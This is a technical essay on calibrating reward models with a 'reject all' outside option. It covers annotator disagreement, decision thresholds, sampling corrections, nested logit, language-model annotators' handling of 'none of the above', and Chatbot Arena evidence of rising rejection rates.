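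In Rho and Lee's experiment on film reviews, "acceptable" meant positive in tone. They took the probability $p$ that a sentiment classifier assigned to the label "positive" and rescaled it to $2(p - 0.5)$, so the true zero was at $p = 0.5$. By this standard, a gushing review that gets the plot wrong is acceptable and a fair, accurate review of a bad film is not. The experiment can show whether a reward model recovers a known zero, but that zero has little to do with the quality of a review.

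Because $C(x)$ varies between prompts, equal scores don't imply equal quality either. Suppose we could measure quality on one scale, and a limerick had a quality of 2 against a bar of 1, while an answer about the dose of a medicine had a quality of 5 against a bar of 5.5. The limerick would score 1 and the medical answer −0.5, although the medical answer has higher quality. A team that averages $R$ over its prompts could raise the average without changing the policy, by attracting more users who ask for limericks.

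A normalized reward belongs to a prompt and response together, because the same response can score above zero for one prompt and below zero for another. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants can tell when a user's remembered preference should guide an answer. In one example, someone at a market stall wants help choosing a coffee, and the assistant has a record that this person only drinks single-origin coffee brewed by hand. Recommending an Ethiopian pour-over suits a user with plenty of credit, but not one who can only afford the self-serve urn. Two annotators checked 200 such pairs of situations, some of them revised beforehand. Both accepted the reply that followed the preference in 157 of the 200 situations meant to call for it, and both rejected it in 165 of the 200 meant to rule it out.

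The chance of acceptance can be compared across prompts. If a summary and a proof both score 1, annotators would accept each 73% of the time when shown alone. A team can use such scores to find the prompts on which people would most often reject its responses.

### The majority and the average

Rho and Lee say that the sign of a response's true reward, $R$, "represents the average preference across a population of labellers". This is correct within their model, where an annotator accepts a lone response when $R$ plus the difference between two noise terms is above zero. If we treat the noise as each annotator's lasting bias, as Sun and colleagues do, that sum is the annotator's net value for the response. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms averages zero, so the average net value is $R$.

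The claim can fail when annotators disagree in a more lopsided way. Suppose the response is a crude joke. For 70% of annotators its reward is 1, and for the other 30%, who find it offensive, its reward is −4. Each annotator still has some noise. The average reward and the overall chance of acceptance are

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-4) = -0.5, \qquad 0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.517.$$

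A reward model fitted to these judgements gives the joke a score of $\log(0.517/0.483) = 0.07$, so it passes the zero threshold even though the average reward is clearly negative.

The average reward can be negative while acceptance stays above 50% because the logistic curve flattens. Someone whose reward is −4 already rejects the joke 98% of the time, so a lower reward barely changes how often they reject it. If the offended annotators' reward fell to −10, the average would drop to −2.3, but acceptance would fall only to 51.2%. This mismatch can't happen when annotators' rewards are spread symmetrically around their average, because each reward above it is matched by one equally far below. It requires a skewed spread, such as a majority with mild views and a minority that objects strongly. I expect that pattern more with jokes, politics and religion than with arithmetic.

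The conflict between average and majority also arises in real opinions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle.

They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of the four possible answers, then combined the groups in two ways. Ranking the answers by average reward put "not at all likely" first. Ranking them by how often each would beat another put the third answer first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group.

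Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward that developers fit to a divided population as the utility of a "mythical" user. For the joke, that reward is 0.07, so the mythical user is almost indifferent to it, though no real annotator is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that fitting one reward to people who disagree means choosing a voting rule, even if it looks like a technical detail. With accept-or-reject labels, the rule is one vote per judgement, which is defensible for a service that wants to satisfy most of its users. Shirali and colleagues prefer the average reward because it weights everyone equally. But each person's reward is measured relative to the noise in their own answers, so someone who answers very consistently counts for more in the average than someone who wavers.

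A divided population also makes a response's score depend on which other responses annotators see, even when nobody's opinion of it changes. Each group's choices may satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives while the combined choices do not. If the joke appears beside a second joke that the majority values at 3 and the offended minority at −4, the second joke takes most of the first one's supporters. The first joke's score, calculated from its picks and the rejections of both responses, falls from 0.07 to −1.32. If the second response is instead a mild pun that the minority values at 3 and the majority at −4, the people who would have rejected both pick the pun, and the joke's score rises to 0.93.

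More annotators would not reveal the average if each gave one anonymous judgement, because such data show only the overall chance of acceptance. Aiyer and Shao study what happens when the same person judges the same pair several times. If an annotator accepts a response $W$ times out of $d$, one of their estimates of that annotator's reward, with $\beta = 1$, is

$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

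For the joke, the expected average of these estimates is 0.02 with four judgements per annotator and just below zero with five. It approaches −0.5 slowly, because an offended annotator accepts the joke only about once in 55 tries. The method assumes that repeated judgements are independent, but people remember their recent answers. It also needs far more judgements from each person than most platforms get. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

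Response times might supply the missing information more easily. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model in which people gather noisy evidence until they have enough to decide, so strong preferences tend to produce quick decisions. The model reduces to Bradley-Terry if the times are ignored, but using them makes it possible to estimate the average preference without knowing who gave which answer. In the joke example, the offended annotators' rejections would be noticeably fast.

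### How often two annotators disagree

PairPref directly measures disagreement about which replies are acceptable. Two annotators independently marked every reply they found acceptable in 400 situations, each with four candidate replies. Lu and colleagues excluded five situations in which one annotator was unsure, which left 1,580 yes-or-no judgements. The annotators agreed on 87.72% of these. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.728. The annotators chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62.0% of situations.

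The annotators agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the user's preference applied. They disagreed mostly about which replies were good enough. One of the four replies always answered an unrelated task, so the overall agreement rate overstates how often they agreed on the other three. If they agreed on all the unrelated replies, they agreed on about 84% of the rest.

The annotators agreed less about when to reject every reply, which is the judgement that sets the zero in the outside-option model. At least one annotator found no acceptable reply in 46 situations, but both did in only 20 of them.

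If each annotator accepts a reply with probability $p$, two of them disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which peaks at 50% when $R = 0$. If every reply scored about 2.7 or −2.7, the disagreement rate would be 12%, though the real replies were surely a mixture of clear and borderline cases. In Rho and Lee's simulation, the true scores run only from −1 to 1, so two simulated annotators judging the same review would disagree at least 39% of the time. The simulated annotators were much noisier than the two people in PairPref, although the tasks differ and two people are a small sample. Two people are also too few to show whether disagreement is skewed, as it is over the joke.

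### The threshold a decision needs

Suppose now that the scores are calibrated, meaning that users accept responses with a score of $R$ a fraction $\sigma(R)$ of the time. A system must either return a response or decline to. It can make two mistakes. A false acceptance returns a response that the user finds unacceptable, and a false rejection withholds one that the user would have accepted. Let $c_{FA}$ and $c_{FR}$ be the costs of these mistakes compared with the right decision. With $p = \sigma(R)$, returning the response has the lower expected cost when

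$$(1-p)\,c_{FA} < p\,c_{FR}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FR}}.$$

Since $p/(1-p) = e^{R}$, the rule is to accept only if

$$R > \log\frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FR}}.$$

| Cost of a false acceptance to a false rejection | Lowest acceptable score | Chance of acceptance at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | −1.10 | 25% |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 90% |
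| 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 99% |

Zero is the right threshold only when giving a bad answer is exactly as harmful as withholding a good one. Elkan (2001) gives the general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment even when it is probably legitimate. Likewise, a medical chatbot should withhold an answer that 80% of users would accept if a bad answer is nine times as harmful as a needless refusal. Rho and Lee recommend a threshold of zero only where speed matters more than an occasional poor response, as in creative writing. Where reliability matters, they use a higher threshold that rises with the number of candidates.

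Elkan warns that people often measure the two costs from different starting points. Suppose a customer-service chatbot can pass a query to a human agent for $4, and a bad answer costs the company $40 while a good one costs nothing. Passing the query on costs $4 whether or not the chatbot's answer was good. A false acceptance therefore costs $36 more than the right decision and a false rejection $4 more, which gives the ratio of 9 to 1. Dividing 40 by 4 would give 10 to 1, which is a harmless error here. But if a bad answer costs only $6, the correct ratio is 2 to 4 and the threshold is −0.69, while dividing 6 by 4 gives a threshold of 0.41. With that higher threshold, the chatbot would pass on many queries that it should have answered.

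Any threshold other than zero depends on the unit of the scores. If a reward model's scores are all twice as large as they should be, a response at zero still has a 50% chance of acceptance, but one at 2.2 has a 75% chance instead of 90%. A company with costs of 9 to 1 would then return many responses it should withhold. Elkan describes a similar problem with naive Bayes classifiers, simple statistical models whose probabilities are too extreme but usually in the right order, and recommends finding the threshold by experiment. For a reward model, that means collecting new accept-or-reject judgements on responses with a range of scores and finding the score at which people accept 90% of responses. With 200 judgements near that score, the measured rate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

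## How sampling, similar responses and reasons for rejecting shift the zero

When annotators can reject every response, a response's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often they pick it to how often they reject everything. Anything that changes this ratio without changing the responses moves the zero. A developer can change the ratio after annotation by discarding data. The ratio also depends on which responses appear together and on whether annotators reject for reasons that have little to do with quality.

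### Deleting rejections

Suppose annotators judge a response in isolation 10,000 times, accepting it 3,776 times and rejecting it 6,224 times. Its reward is $\log(3{,}776/6{,}224) = -0.50$, which falls below the zero threshold. A developer who thinks the dataset has too many rejections then deletes half of them at random. The reward fitted to the remaining data is $\log(3{,}776/3{,}112) = 0.19$, so the same response now passes. Halving the rejections doubles the ratio inside the logarithm, which adds $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the reward.

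Rho and Lee give the general formula, which they take from Manski and Lerman's *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (1977). Let $Q(i)$ be option $i$'s share of all judgements and $H(i)$ its share after the developer has altered the data, with option 0 standing for rejection. The fitted reward is then

$$R'(x,y_i) = R(x,y_i) + \left[\log\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)} - \log\frac{H(0)}{Q(0)}\right].$$

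In the example, acceptances rise from 37.8% to 54.8% of the data and rejections fall from 62.2% to 45.2%. The two logarithms are 0.37 and −0.32, and their difference is 0.69.

In Rho and Lee's formula, rebalancing adds a number to the reward but does not multiply it, so it changes the offset and not the scale. If the developer deletes only rejections, and does so at random, the number is the same for every response to the prompt. Rho and Lee nonetheless conclude that developers must avoid rebalancing because it "corrupts the reward's scale and offset".

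The offset can also be removed by weighting the observations. Economists call sampling choice-based when a person's chance of being in the dataset depends on what they chose. It can save money, since bus passengers are cheapest to survey on the bus. Manski and Lerman set out to show that the parameters of a choice model can still be inferred from such data, and to develop a suitable estimator. Their method weights each observation to undo the sampling. For example, a developer who has deleted half of the rejections would count each remaining one twice.

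The multinomial logit allows an even simpler correction. *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) restates the known result that ignoring the sampling shifts only the model's estimated constants, each by the logarithm of its option's sampling rate. The developer can therefore train on the reduced data as usual and subtract 0.69 from every score. This assumes that the network can shift all its scores by the same amount, which is easy if its last layer includes a constant term. Alternatively, the developer can replace the outside option's 1 in the denominator with 0.5 during training, and the rewards then need no correction.

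So rebalancing is safe if the developer records the rates and corrects for them. Rho and Lee's advice is still a sensible default, because uncorrected rebalancing does severe damage. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 annotators picked the first response to one prompt, 30 picked the second and 20 rejected both. On the other prompt, the counts were 10, 6 and 84. A developer who wants rejections to make up a third of the data for every prompt would duplicate the 20 rejections to get 40, and cut the 84 down to 8. The rewards are then 0.22 and −0.29 on both prompts, so rebalancing has erased the difference between a prompt the policy handles well and one it handles badly, much as centering does.

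If the fraction of rejections kept is unknown, no amount of data can correct the shift, because a dataset that has lost half its rejections looks exactly like a complete dataset from more lenient annotators. Rejections can also be lost unintentionally. If annotators tend to skip a task when both responses are bad, and a fifth of would-be rejections disappear this way, every reward rises by $\log(1/0.8) = 0.22$. If a developer deletes all the rejections, as Nvidia did with HelpSteer2-Preference, none remain to reweight.

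Collecting extra judgements on one kind of prompt, such as medical questions, changes the overall rejection rate but not the rewards for each prompt, because the selection does not depend on what the annotators chose.

### Two responses that are nearly the same

Transport economists illustrate the weakness of the independence assumption with two buses. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. The new colour gives drivers no reason to switch, so half of the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each colour of bus. But the multinomial logit predicts a third for each option, because it keeps the odds of driving against taking the red bus at one to one and the blue bus is as attractive as the red one. The model therefore wrongly predicts that a sixth of all commuters will switch from driving to taking the bus.

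On an annotation form, two identical responses are the buses and rejection is the car. Suppose that annotators would accept a certain response half the time, so its reward is 0, and that the form shows it twice. A second copy gives nobody a reason to accept what they would otherwise reject. Annotators still reject both half the time and pick each copy a quarter of the time. The multinomial logit then gives each copy a reward of

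$$\log\frac{0.25}{0.50} = -0.69.$$

With $n$ copies of a response, the picks split equally among them, and each copy's fitted reward is $R - \log n$ for any true reward $R$. A response shown with one copy of itself therefore scores above zero only if annotators would accept it more than two thirds of the time.

Copies would cause no error in the multinomial logit if every option had one. Heckman, in *Classical Discrete Choice Theory*, describes this property as invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set. For example, people choose coffee over tea just as often when the menu lists each twice. An annotation form can list near-copies of a response but has only one reject button, so the expansion is not uniform.

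Near-copies are common because developers usually draw all the responses to a prompt from one policy. The draws are independent, but the annotators' noise may not be, and the model assumes that it is. An annotator who dislikes bullet points will mark down both responses if the policy always uses them, and one who misreads the question will misjudge both. Training adds to the problem by concentrating the policy on the kinds of response that score well.

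The size of the shift varies between prompts. A good policy gives practically the same answer every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, so the fitted reward falls by nearly the full 0.69. Two poems on the same theme may have little in common, in which case their rewards hardly change. Annotators would then seem to have a stricter standard for factual questions than for creative ones. Rho and Lee expect that pattern anyway, but duplicates could produce it even if people's standards were the same. The shift matters for borderline responses, but it does no harm for a short factual answer that nearly everyone accepts, since a reward of 3 would only fall to 2.3.

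### Nested logit

The nested logit relaxes the independence assumption by grouping similar options into a nest and letting their noise terms move together. For annotation, the natural design puts all the responses in one nest and leaves rejection outside it. Let $\mu \ge 1$ measure how closely the noise terms in the nest are linked. The general formula in Bierlaire and colleagues then becomes

$$A = \Big(\sum_{j} e^{\mu R_j}\Big)^{1/\mu}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+A}, \qquad P(y_i) = \frac{A}{1+A}\cdot\frac{e^{\mu R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu R_j}}.$$

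$A$ is the combined attraction of the responses. When $\mu = 1$, it is the sum of $e^{R}$ over the responses, and the formulas reduce to the multinomial logit. As $\mu$ grows, $A$ approaches the $e^{R}$ of the best response, so a copy of that response adds less and less to $A$. The chance of accepting a lone response is $\sigma(R)$ for every $\mu$.

The table shows two responses that each have a true reward of zero.

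| $\mu$ | Correlation of the noise | Annotators reject both | Reward fitted by a multinomial logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 41% | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 46% | −0.52 |
| Infinite (identical responses) | 1 | 50% | −0.69 |

Estimating $\mu$ requires more varied data than Rho and Lee's experiment provides, because it always showed two responses. The shares of picks and rejections give only two free numbers for three unknowns, the two rewards and $\mu$. Showing some of the responses alone would solve this, because their acceptance rates give $R$ directly. A single $\mu$ for the whole dataset would also be too crude, because it would treat two poems as if they were as similar as two statements that Australia's capital is Canberra. A developer could let $\mu$ depend on how similar the texts are, or avoid showing near-copies together.

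Under nested logit, subtracting the logarithm of the rate still corrects for deleted data if the developer deleted only rejections, because that deletion shifts every reward in the nest equally. The correction can fail when the rates differ within the nest, for example if annotators tend to pick whichever response comes first and the developer deletes half of those picks to compensate.

Bierlaire and colleagues simulated a problem of this kind with 507,600 travellers, who chose between an ordinary train, a planned high-speed train and a car. The ordinary train and the car shared a nest. Travellers who took the ordinary train were 13% of the population but 60% of each sample of 5,000. Over 100 samples, a method that ignored the sampling gave significantly wrong estimates for most of the parameters.

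A new estimator, which fits the sampling rates along with the other parameters, recovered every parameter except the constant for the high-speed train. That train was alone in its nest, and for such an option the data determine only the sum of its constant and the logarithm of its sampling rate. Rejection is also alone in its nest, so nested logit can't detect whether rejections were deleted without being recorded.

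### Rejections that are not about quality

People may reject every response because they find it hard to pick one, although this report has so far treated every rejection as meaning that no response was good enough. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, attributes much of shoppers' reluctance to buy to the difficulty of selecting one option. Shoppers decline to choose more often when the options are hard to tell apart, even if any of them would be acceptable. The way a researcher sets up the decision can also change how often people decline the same options.

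If the same share of annotators reject both responses because they can't decide between them, the fitted rewards of good responses fall the most, because good responses should rarely be rejected. Suppose that two equally good responses each have a reward of 2, so annotators should reject both 6% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of the annotators who would have picked one of them can't decide and reject both instead. Rejections rise to 16%, and each fitted reward falls from 2 to 0.99. If both rewards are −2, the same behaviour lowers them only to −2.13, because annotators were already rejecting both 79% of the time.

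Showing one response at a time avoids this difficulty but may make people more likely to reject a response. Mochon (2013), in *Single Option Aversion*, found that people may refuse a product, such as a Sony DVD player, when it is offered alone but buy it when another model is also available. Mochon attributes this to people wanting to look further when they see only one option. Annotators have nowhere else to look, so the effect may be weaker for them. Still, a developer who compares acceptance rates for single responses and pairs should not assume that any difference comes from correlated noise.

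Annotators may reject some responses just to save effort. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) examines whether a no-opinion option discourages some people from thinking about a survey question. A reject button could have the same effect, since pressing it is quicker than comparing two long answers. If 5% of all judgements are thoughtless rejections, even a response that every attentive annotator accepts can't score above $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$.

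Market researchers have used a "None" option for decades, and some are wary of reading its level literally. Sawtooth Software, which sells survey tools, recommends in its manual using the percentage of "None" answers to compare groups or individuals, not as an absolute figure. It also warns that when a study shows only some of a product's features at a time, the estimated value of "None" varies considerably with the number of features shown.

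### Asking two questions

If there is only one reject button, annotators use it both when they can't choose and when nothing is acceptable, so the data don't separate the two reasons. A comparison is also lost whenever someone rejects everything. *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006) examines a dual-response design as a possible remedy for that loss. People first have to choose among the options, then choose again and are allowed to take none.

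Annotators would first choose the better response and then say whether they would accept it. Every judgement would then provide a comparison. An annotator who can't separate two excellent responses would still have to pick one but could then accept it, so indecision would no longer lower the estimated quality.

The acceptance answers need careful handling because each annotator judges only their favourite response. If two responses have rewards of zero and independent noise, the multinomial logit implies that annotators reject both a third of the time and accept their favourite two thirds of the time. A developer who fitted those answers with ordinary logistic regression would give each response a reward of $\log 2 = 0.69$, which is too high by the same amount that the rewards of duplicates are too low. The correct calculation treats a "no" to the favourite as a rejection of both. It is simpler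 to ask annotators whether each response is acceptable. Logistic regression then applies to each answer directly, and identical responses no longer cause a shift, since annotators accept each copy half the time.

A single reward may not fit both which response annotators prefer and whether they would accept it. Hung, Liu and colleagues found in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* that people considered their budget when asked whether they would buy their preferred product, but not when asked which product they preferred. Similarly, annotators might prefer the livelier of two answers about a medicine and consider the danger of an error only when asked whether they would accept that answer.

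Developers can check whether acceptance answers agree with pairwise preferences. If annotators accept one response 80% of the time and another 50% of the time, the rewards are 1.39 and 0, and the model predicts that 80% will prefer the first. If only 60% do, the acceptance and preference questions measure different things, or annotators answer one of them less consistently. Developers should then use the acceptance answers to set the zero, because only those answers concern acceptability.

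A good form would therefore record several answers separately. It would ask which response is better and include a button for annotators who can't tell. Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) study a similar "not sure" button in comparisons of image quality, which is meant to spare people effort and remove the noise that comes from guessing. The form would then ask whether each response is acceptable for a specific use, such as sending the answer to a customer. It would also let annotators say they lack the knowledge to judge a proof without rejecting it. Developers should store all of these answers and every skipped task, because they can't correct for omissions that nobody recorded.

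### When the annotator is a language model

Language models used in place of annotators have their own difficulty with rejecting every option. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested four models on matching problems, such as reassigning houses among their owners so that no group could do better by trading among themselves. In one task, the models only had to select a valid solution from four or five candidates or answer "none of the above".

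When one of the candidates was valid, no model chose "none of the above". When none was valid, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, OSS-120B 56% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 3%. Nearly all the wrong selections met a weaker version of the required condition.

Labels with too few rejections make the fitted rewards too high. The table shows by how much if a model annotator rejects both responses in only a fraction $h$ of the cases in which people would, and otherwise divides its picks between the responses as people do. It applies the highest and lowest of the four rates to the same two prompts as before, on which people reject both responses 20% and 84% of the time. The scores are for the better response.

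| Annotator | Easy prompt: rejects both | Score | Hard prompt: rejects both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 0.92 | 84% | −2.13 |
| Model with $h = 0.61$ | 12% | 1.50 | 51% | −0.52 |
| Model with $h = 0.03$ | 0.6% | 4.64 | 2.5% | 3.19 |

At the lower rate, a response that people mostly reject gets a score that implies 96% acceptance. At the higher rate, the shift is 0.59 on the easy prompt and 1.61 on the hard one, so subtracting the same number from every score won't correct it. These missed rejections become picks instead of dropping out of the data as deleted rejections do, and there are more of them where the responses are worse.

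A developer who knows $h$ can instead correct the rejection rate. If the model never rejects when people would pick a response, dividing 51% by an $h$ of 0.61 recovers the 84%. The same division is almost useless when $h$ is 0.03, because in 100 judgements of the hard prompt the model would reject about 2.5 times, give or take 1.6, and the corrected rate would be 84%, give or take 52 points.

These rates come from matching problems, which are a different task from judging an essay or a piece of advice. All four models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But earlier evidence shows the same tendency. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, gave 28 language models multiple-choice exam questions and replaced the correct answer with "none of the above". Accuracy fell by 30 to 50%. The drop was smallest in mathematics, where a model can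 work out the answer before looking at the options. It was much larger in subjects like business ethics, which resemble most chatbot requests in that the model has to weigh the options against each other.

The wording of the option mattered too. GPT-4o mini was right 48% of the time when the option read "None of the above" and 38% when it read "Answer not found". Training on such questions raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 29% to 58% when "none of the above" was correct, but lowered it from 64% to 55% when that option was wrong. The trained model apparently rejected the other options too often.

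Over-rejection also occurs without special training. In another task, Hosseini and colleagues asked which of two items someone preferred, given a long list of that person's other preferences. On questions with a definite answer, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 100% to 33% when "not enough information to decide" was added as an option, although the same model almost never chose "none of the above". The most likely bias in labels from a language model is therefore a zero that is too lenient, but the direction of the bias can change with the task and the wording.

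A developer can measure both kinds of error by having people judge a few hundred of the same prompts, including plenty on which every response is bad. Let $f$ be the share of cases in which the model rejects everything although people would pick a response. If people would reject at rate $q$, the model rejects at rate $q' = hq + f(1-q)$, and so

$$q = \frac{q' - f}{h - f}.$$

The correction makes the model's rejection rate match that of people, who also find it hard to reject every option. Tam and colleagues cite a study of students whose average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer.

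## How the standard for an acceptable answer moved on Chatbot Arena

People's standards can also change. If users come to expect more of chatbots, a response that most of them accept this year may fall below the rejection threshold next year. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked how often users rejected answers from models whose versions were fixed.

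### Four votes on two anonymous answers

A visitor to the site writes a prompt and receives answers from two models that the platform picks. The visitor then votes for the first answer, the second answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. "Both are bad" is an outside option, and each voter decides how good an answer must be to be acceptable. LMArena, the site's later operator, tells visitors they may find that both responses "aren't up to your standards".

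Ratings based on wins and losses discard this information. When Chen and colleagues rate the models' strength, for instance, they count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, just like a tie. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, use the rejections to set a zero instead. They train a language model to read a prompt and predict how well each of 130 chatbots will do on it, and they add a fictitious "bad" model with a score of zero. If the two chatbots have scores $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, then

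$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_A}+e^{\beta_B}}.$$

This is the multinomial logit's formula for rejecting two responses. Frick and colleagues published it several months before Rho and Lee proposed their reward model. Ties do not enter the formula, so a tie counts as acceptance. Frick and colleagues conclude that a model's score "speaks to its absolute quality". But the formula also has no term for the date of a vote, so a score means the same thing over time only if voters' standards do not change.

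Chen and colleagues describe a vote in terms of the quality that the voter perceives in each answer, $q_a$ and $q_b$, and a threshold $r$. The voter calls both answers bad when the better one falls short:

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

The threshold $r$ corresponds to $C(x)$ in the outside-option model. Voters may reject the same two models more often because they have raised $r$, or because they read more closely and notice more flaws. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier in both cases, since we cannot tell them apart from the votes. The answers may also be worse for reasons unrelated to the voters' standards, such as harder prompts.

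To keep the models constant, Chen and colleagues used only dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, and models with published weights. They excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, because their providers could change the model behind the name. This left 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of 106 models. Voters called both answers bad in 17.1% of these votes.

### Harsher verdicts on the same pairs

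The main analysis compares each pair of models only with itself. It gives every pair $p$ its own base rate of rejection, $\alpha_p$, and estimates a common monthly change $\beta$:

$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_p + \beta \times \text{months since May 2023} + \text{error}.$$

The estimate of $\beta$ is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. It comes from many short, overlapping series, because few pairs stayed on the site for the whole period. Half of the votes were on pairs that the site offered for about two months or less, and 92% of the votes were from 2024. Among the few pairs that people judged over at least six months, the estimate was 1.10 points a month.

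Chen and colleagues also looked at the fourteen pairs that voters judged at least 50 times in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The rejection rate rose for every pair, and the combined rate went from 15.5% to 23.3%. On average, the later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones. This comparison needs no regression, and it includes some of the strongest models of 2023 as well as small open ones.

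The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. Voters' preferences between the answers were stable in 2024. When they picked an answer, they picked the stronger model's about 66.5% of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the 7.4 months of data for that year, the 95% interval for the change in that rate is −1.9 to 1.9 points, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

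The outside-option model predicts this pattern if the threshold alone moves, because a higher $C(x)$ lowers both normalized rewards by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Bradley-Terry scores fitted only to the picks would not have shown the rise in rejections.

The evidence from 2023 is less clear. The stronger model's share of picks fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Less attentive voters or a decline in the stronger models could cause such a fall. There were few votes in those months, on a small set of early models, so the fall may not mean much. But the fourteen pairs include votes from this period, so something besides a higher threshold may have contributed to their rise.

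### The change as a normalized reward

Chen and colleagues don't convert their results into rewards, but the outside-option model makes this easy. Suppose the two responses in each of the fourteen pairs are equally good, and count a tie as acceptance. The formula for converting a rejection rate into a reward then gives

$$R_{\text{early}} = \log\frac{0.845}{2\times 0.155} = 1.00, \qquad R_{\text{late}} = \log\frac{0.767}{2\times 0.233} = 0.50.$$

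Voters shown one such response alone would have accepted it 73% of the time in the early period and 62% in the late one. An unchanged response that scored 0.50 in the early period would score zero in the late one.

The rewards fall by 0.50 even if the responses aren't equally good. If the stronger one gets two thirds of the picks, the rewards fall from 1.29 and 0.60 to 0.79 and 0.09. Similarity between the responses doesn't affect the fall either. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found in the same voting log that votes between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict, and suggests that the noise in judgements of related models may be correlated. The nested logit, which allows for such correlation, gives different rewards but the same fall, as long as the correlation stays constant.

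Differences between prompts affect the calculation. Suppose voters initially reject both responses 30% of the time on half of the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half. The average is still 15.5%, but the rewards must now fall by 0.64 to raise it to 23.3%, because the easy prompts contribute almost nothing to the rise. The figure of 0.50 therefore probably underestimates the shift on a typical prompt.

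Across the whole site, standards rose about as much as the models improved. The average rating of the models in use rose by 245 points on the Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, or by 1.41 in the units of $R$. With a fixed standard, the outside-option model would predict a fall in rejections from 19.4% in May 2023 to about 5.5% in August 2024. The actual rate in August 2024 was 20.6%, which would require the standard to have risen by about 1.5 in the same units.

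The trend within pairs suggests a smaller rise. By August 2024, the rejection rate for the same pairs was 17.8 percentage points above its May 2023 level. If it started at 19.4%, this corresponds to a fall of 0.90 in the rewards. The difference may be because newer models gained more in head-to-head contests than in acceptability, for example through better formatting. A gain of 1 in a pairwise rating may therefore not raise the normalized reward by 1.

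### Harder prompts, altered models and a changing website

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to test other explanations. The table shows the main results, including those for individual voters.

| Votes or comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Controlling for prompt content and conversation | 1.57 |
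| Easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Pairs of models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| First votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

People may ask harder questions as they learn what chatbots can do. The log does not contain the prompts, but it includes their language and length, whether they involve code or mathematics, and seven tags such as complexity. One language model assigned all the tags by the same written criteria, so their meaning did not change over time. Controlling for these features barely reduced the trend. The estimate from votes on prompts that recur very often was 1.61, but there were so few of these votes that the 95% interval includes zero.

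The recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Much of the rest is noise in individual votes, but some of it must come from differences in difficulty that the tags miss. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how much the missing features would have to matter to explain the whole trend. They assumed that these features bias the trend in proportion to their importance, as the recorded ones do. The trend would then disappear only if all features together explained 23% of the variation. If they explained 10%, the trend would still be 0.98 points a month. Harder prompts could account for a good part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

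A company can also change a fixed model's hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by tracking answer length, controlling for the opponent and for the prompt's length and language. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew by 5.9% a month and those from gpt-4-0125-preview shrank by 4.0%, so a model's behaviour can change even when its version does not. Only eight of the 40 models they checked had a stable answer length, and rejections of pairs drawn from those eight still rose by 1.16 points a month. This is less than the overall rise, which may mean that changes in how models were served caused part of the overall rise, though these pairs also cover different models and dates.

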